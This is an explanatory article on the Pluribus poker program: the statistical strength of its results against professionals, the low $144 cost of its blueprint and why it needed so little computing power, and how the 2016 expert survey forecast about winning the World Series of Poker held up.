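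The professionals' lead over Claudico in 2015 was about equally strong, between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors if Sam Ganzfried used a two-sided test. Both results are significant at the 95 percent level by a one-sided test but not by a two-sided test. Carnegie Mellon had called the 2015 result a statistical tie.

The second experiment considerably strengthens the case for Pluribus. Its lead over Elias and Ferguson was 2.2 standard errors, significant by either test. Giving the two experiments equal weight puts Pluribus about 2.9 standard errors above zero, and luck alone would produce a lead that large about once in 500 times. Adding Loeliger lowers the average in the second format to 23 mbb/game, but his standard error was the smallest, so the average is still about 2.2 standard errors above zero. His own result is compatible with anything from a loss of 25 mbb/game to a gain of 15, so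 it does not show that Pluribus was better than him.

The two formats also test different things. When one human played five copies of Pluribus, the copies all used a strategy from the same self-play, as if five players in the clock example had already agreed on where to stand. In the main experiment, Pluribus was the outsider, and its strategy had to work among five humans who had learned the game elsewhere. That makes the main experiment the better test of the objection from equilibrium theory, although its statistical evidence is weaker.

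The main result also does not show that Pluribus was the best player at the table. Its winnings came from five opponents combined, so the average professional lost about 10 mbb/game to it. One of them could have been winning more than Pluribus while the others lost heavily. AIVAT could not settle this because it would have required the humans' strategies.

The professionals also had less time to look for weaknesses than Libratus's opponents had. Each played about 3,800 hands on average, compared with 30,000 in the 2017 match. However, Pluribus had no overnight repairs, and its strategy did not adapt to its opponents. Les told Lu that the players tried everything they could to find a weakness and failed. Facebook AI thought that thousands of hands over several days gave them ample time. That is doubtful, because Libratus's opponents needed several days just to find that it handled certain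 opening bets badly.

Facebook AI gave the *p*-value for the main experiment as 0.021, while the paper gives 0.028, probably because Facebook included 13 hands played beyond the agreed 10,000. The paper leaves those hands out. According to the supplement, including them would have raised the reported win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game, which gives a *p*-value of 0.021 if the standard error is unchanged. Leaving them out made Pluribus look slightly worse, but it was the right choice because the number of hands had been fixed in advance. The 13 hands would have moved the average by about 3 mbb/game, which shows how much luck remained even after AIVAT.

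Others have since reused the hands that Brown and Sandholm published. PHH's *Validation*, part of the documentation for a file format for poker hands, describes checks that the records are internally consistent and match the stated payoffs. These checks don't test the win rate, which is the most important number. Independent researchers were poorly placed to check it, because they could recount the chips but would have needed Pluribus's strategy to repeat the AIVAT calculation. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because they thought releasing it could harm commercial poker. They also declared a financial interest in two companies that had licensed most of it.

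### What $144 paid for

Brown and Sandholm computed the blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. They estimated that renting the same computing power would cost about $144 at the reduced rates cloud providers charge for spare capacity. Libratus's blueprint had taken 6 million core hours, about 480 times as many, which would cost roughly $70,000 at the same rate.

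Pluribus also needed little hardware while it played. The comparison below is Brown and Sandholm's.

| Program | Opponents | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, chess, 1997 | 480 custom chips |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, Go, 2016 | 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors |
| Libratus | Four heads-up specialists, 2017 | 100 processors |
| Pluribus | Professionals at six-player tables, 2019 | 2 processors |

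Pluribus took between 1 and 33 seconds to search a situation. It averaged 20 seconds a hand when playing copies of itself, about twice as fast as professionals. The low cost of preparing its strategy was more unusual than the modest hardware it used during play, since DeepStack had already beaten professionals with a single graphics card in 2016.

The $144 covers only one successful calculation. It excludes the researchers' salaries, the search during the matches, and test runs, which had used 13 million of Libratus's 25 million core hours. The players' fees in the two experiments described in the paper came to $56,000, almost 400 times the cost of the blueprint. The team used a machine with 3 terabytes of memory at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center rather than renting a cheap cloud server, although Pluribus needed less than a sixth of that memory.

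The largest omission from the $144 figure is earlier research. Facebook AI credited Sandholm's group with 16 years of work on strategic reasoning, and Brown and Sandholm say that code from his laboratory made up most of Pluribus. Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University that multiplayer poker had been an open milestone "for decades". With the finished code, $144 would have been enough to reproduce the blueprint, but not to develop Pluribus from nothing.

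### Why it was so cheap

Even so, people who knew the field were surprised by how little computing power Pluribus needed. "It's amazing this can be done at all," Sandholm told Scientific American, and he was also struck that it needed "no extreme hardware". Les was particularly impressed that Pluribus played faster than Libratus on much less computing power. Libratus had needed a supercomputer for two players, and the problem of solving the rest of a hand grows exponentially with each additional player. Anyone who extrapolated from Libratus would have expected six-player poker to require far more computing power than was available. Facebook AI wrote that the older techniques would not have worked even with 10,000 times as much.

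That extrapolation was sound for the old search method, but Pluribus did not use that method. In their supplement, Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computing and memory required by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. They suspect that Linear CFR made the calculation about three times faster and that changes to how the program skipped bad actions roughly doubled its speed again. Pluribus also allocated memory only for betting sequences that came up in self-play, which cut memory use by more than half. They did not measure how much each change contributed to Pluribus's results against people, because testing every version against professionals would have cost too much.

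The search also let Pluribus use a less detailed blueprint. Libratus relied on its blueprint for most of the first two betting rounds, so the blueprint had to be detailed there. Pluribus usually played from its blueprint only in the first round, and after that used it mainly as a rough guide to how players might continue. Brown and Sandholm chose the blueprint's size so that a compressed copy would fit in the 128 gigabytes of memory on the machine that played the matches. A more detailed blueprint would have played better, but it would have needed more memory or slowed the search.

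Shorter stacks probably also helped Pluribus use less computation than Libratus. Pluribus played with 100 big blinds, the usual amount at six-player tables, and Brown had told Pempus in 2017 that programs have more trouble as stacks get deeper because the number of options grows.

An attentive reader could have predicted that Pluribus would need less computing power than Libratus. Modicum had beaten two competition winners after 700 core hours of preparation, and the paper describing it appeared 14 months before Pluribus was announced. That result showed that Libratus's supercomputer was a poor guide to what the next program would need, although it did not show that the method would beat professionals at a six-player table.

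## Whether the 2016 expert forecast on the World Series of Poker came true

In spring 2016, the year after Claudico's match and the year before Libratus's, several hundred machine-learning researchers answered a survey about when computers would master various tasks, including playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The median answer for that task was three years. The Pluribus paper appeared almost exactly three years after the survey, and later reviewers counted the forecast as correct. But the World Series is a set of live tournaments, and the Pluribus experiments used a different format.

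### The question and the answers

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues. They report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) that they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The sample covered machine learning in general, so few respondents are likely to have worked on poker.

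AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave each respondent a random four of 32 tasks. The poker task read, in full, "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The survey asked when this would be "feasible", meaning that a leading, well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to. It told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so the forecast could come true without a program ever entering the tournament.

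Half the respondents estimated years for fixed probabilities, and the other half estimated probabilities for fixed years.

| Version of the question | Median answers on poker |
|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 1, 3 and 5.5 years |
| How likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 70%, 90% and 99% |

These answers are inconsistent. The first group gave AI a 90 percent chance of reaching the poker milestone within five and a half years, while the second gave it only a 70 percent chance within ten. The answers for many of the other tasks were inconsistent in the same way, and Grace (2017) concluded that the researchers' guesses were "not super reliable", though better than nothing.

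Only 37 people answered this question, and they were divided between its two versions, so the three-year median is probably based on fewer than 20 people's answers.

### Why some accounts say four years

Grace and her colleagues gave a figure of 3.6 years in their paper, not three. That rounds to four, which is probably why some accounts say that researchers expected a win within four years.

The 3.6-year forecast combines answers to both versions of the question. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the chance rose over time, then averaged the curves and found when the average reached 50 percent.

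Fitting one curve to each group's median answers gives nearly the same result. The first group's curve reaches 50 percent after about three years and the second's after a little under six. At 3.6 years, the first is at about 65 percent and the second at about 35, so their average is 50.

Three years after the survey was May or June 2019, and 3.6 years after it was around the start of 2020. Both figures were close, since the Pluribus paper came out in July 2019.

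The forecast also clearly predates Pluribus. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) released a preprint with the 3.6-year figure two years earlier. Libratus had won its match by then, but the surveyed researchers had answered before either Libratus or DeepStack played professionals.

The survey's definition of feasibility makes the exact match in dates less impressive. By that definition, a task is feasible once a lab could finish it within a year, which may be well before anyone does. If Pluribus met the standard and a team could have built it in under a year, the task was feasible by about mid-2018, two years after the survey. That falls between the dates the first group gave for a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance.

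### How reviewers scored the forecast

In a February 2023 blog post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities judged that ten of the survey's 32 tasks had been achieved, including poker. By his count, poker was the only task that the median respondent had expected by then with 90 percent confidence.

He used only the version of the question that asked for years. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, and he allowed one year for a lab to do the work. He therefore compared the results with what respondents had expected after five and a half years. If that point fell between two of their answers, he used the lower probability. He treated any probability below 10 percent as 10 percent.

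He then calculated a Brier score, which measures how far probabilities are from what happened. For each forecast, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Poker contributed

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. The post originally gave 0.19, but its author raised the figure after changing his mind about two other tasks.

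A score of 0.21 is not especially good. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be achieved could have scored the same by giving each a 31 percent chance. However, the rounding made the experts look less accurate than they were. For example, they gave simple Python programming a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, and the review counted this as 10 percent.

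The overall score depends heavily on the poker forecast. If the reviewer had decided that the poker task was still unmet, that forecast would have scored 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the average would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. The experts would have lost two-thirds of their advantage over someone who always said 50 percent.

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on the AI Impacts surveys, also reports that three judges all agreed that Pluribus had met the standard in 2019. Judgments on other tasks sometimes differed. For example, Alexander counted writing a good high-school history essay as achieved, while the Rethink Priorities review did not.

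### How a tournament differs from the games Pluribus played

The best-known event at the World Series is the Main Event, a no-limit hold'em tournament, and most respondents probably had it in mind. Its tables start with about nine players, compared with six in the Pluribus experiments. Players who lose all their chips are eliminated, and play continues until one player has all the chips.

Stack sizes also change during a tournament, because players carry their wins and losses from hand to hand and the blinds rise on a schedule. Someone with 20,000 chips has 100 big blinds when the big blind is 200, but only ten when it reaches 2,000. Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with 100 big blinds. Pluribus computed its blueprint for six players with stacks of that size, so it had no ready strategy for nine players or for a stack of ten big blinds.

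Tournaments also pay by finishing position, which changes what chips are worth. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are the last three players, with equal skill and equal stacks. The prizes are $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000, so each player wins $33,333 on average. Ann can play Ben for all their chips with an even chance of winning.

If she loses, she finishes third and gets $20,000. If she wins, she has two-thirds of the chips against Carl, and therefore a two-thirds chance of first prize. On average that is worth

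⅔ × $50,000 + ⅓ × $30,000 = $43,333.

The gamble is therefore worth $31,667 to Ann, or $1,667 less than she had before. She would need a 57 percent chance of winning the hand to break even. Carl gains $3,333 without playing, because either Ann or Ben will be knocked out. In a cash game, where chips can be exchanged for money at any time, the same gamble would cost Ann nothing on average. A program built for cash games would take too many such risks in a tournament.

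The prizes have limited bearing on the forecast because the survey question was about winning the tournament, not earning the most money from it. Ann has a one-third chance of finishing first if she avoids the gamble, and the same chance (½ × ⅔) if she takes it. A program designed only to win the title could therefore value chips much as Pluribus did. The changing stacks and larger tables are stronger objections than the prizes.

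Pluribus played elite professionals, but in the Main Event it would also face many amateurs. It did not adapt to its opponents, so a professional who spots an amateur's mistakes might collect chips faster. But a program can profit from weak players without adapting, as Cepheus did in limit hold'em.

### Whether a lab could have built a tournament program

The survey's definition makes these objections easier to answer, because the forecast could come true without Pluribus being a tournament program, as long as a well-funded lab could have made one within a year.

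The low cost of Pluribus suggests that a lab could have adapted it to the World Series of Poker. Its blueprint, the strategy it computed before play, cost only about $144. At that price, a lab could have computed 100 blueprints for different stack sizes and numbers of players for $14,400. Nine-player blueprints would have cost more because extra players make the game larger, although short stacks make it smaller by leaving fewer possible bets. Unequal stacks would have added many more combinations, but Pluribus also searched during play, so its blueprint only had to be a rough guide.

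The first group's 90 percent date was the end of 2021, which gave a lab more than two years after the Pluribus paper to adapt the method. There was no obvious theoretical obstacle. That a lab could have done it in that time is still an inference from the cost and design of Pluribus, because its matches did not test nine-player tables or changing stacks.

The survey did not require a general-purpose system either, so a program that could only play hold'em would count. Since one capable program from one lab is enough, poor play by a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, would not count against the forecast.

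### Why an actual victory would be a poor test

Whether a program wins the Main Event is a poor test of the forecast, because luck has far too much influence on who wins a single tournament.

Suppose 10,000 people enter. The average player's chance of winning is 1 in 10,000. A player with ten times that chance would be extraordinarily good, yet would win only once in 1,000 attempts:

10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000.

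Playing one Main Event a year, that player would have about a 5 percent chance of winning at least once in 50 years, and would need 693 attempts to have an even chance. A program could therefore be far better than the average entrant and still not win for centuries.

A victory would not prove much either. If 100 of the 10,000 entrants were this good, someone from the rest of the field would still win nine times out of ten. For the same reason, the titles held by the former world champions who played Pluribus don't alone show that they were among the best players in the world. Their long records as professionals are better evidence.

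Taken literally, "well enough to win" is also far too easy a standard, because any competent player could win with enough luck. The most sensible reading is that a program can play tournament hold'em at least as well as the strongest professionals. Pluribus came close to demonstrating that level of play in six-player cash games, and a lab could probably have extended Pluribus's methods to tournaments within a year. On that reading, the forecast very likely came true, though the evidence is indirect.

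### What researchers said when asked again

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, along with those of a larger survey in 2023. Both surveys asked about poker in the same words. The organisers kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought it had been achieved, so including poker does not mean they considered it unsolved.

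The 738 respondents in 2022 were much less optimistic about poker than those in 2016. According to Alexander, their median date for a 50 percent chance was 2027, eight years after both the 2016 median and Pluribus. The date for a typical task slipped by only three years between the surveys, and poker's slipped the most.

Some respondents may have taken the question literally and known that no program had won the tournament, and others may not have heard of Pluribus. But the 2022 respondents made similar mistakes about tasks unrelated to tournaments. Alexander's judges thought that programs had learned in 2021 to sort unfamiliar images into groups and to write simple Python code, yet the 2022 respondents forecast both for 2025.

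Respondents to the 2022 survey may have suspected a trick, since surveys rarely ask when something that has already happened will become possible. Alexander checked this explanation with five tasks that his judges thought ChatGPT had achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. He suggests that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. That would explain why the 2022 respondents still placed poker several years away, but not why they gave it five years when the 2016 group had given it three. The 2016 figure came from so few people that chance could explain some of the difference.

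In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered the next survey, and each task received about 250 estimates. Poker was again among the tasks they expected soonest. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports another AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2024. Answers given that late are better evidence of how researchers understand the question than of what a lab could have built by 2019.
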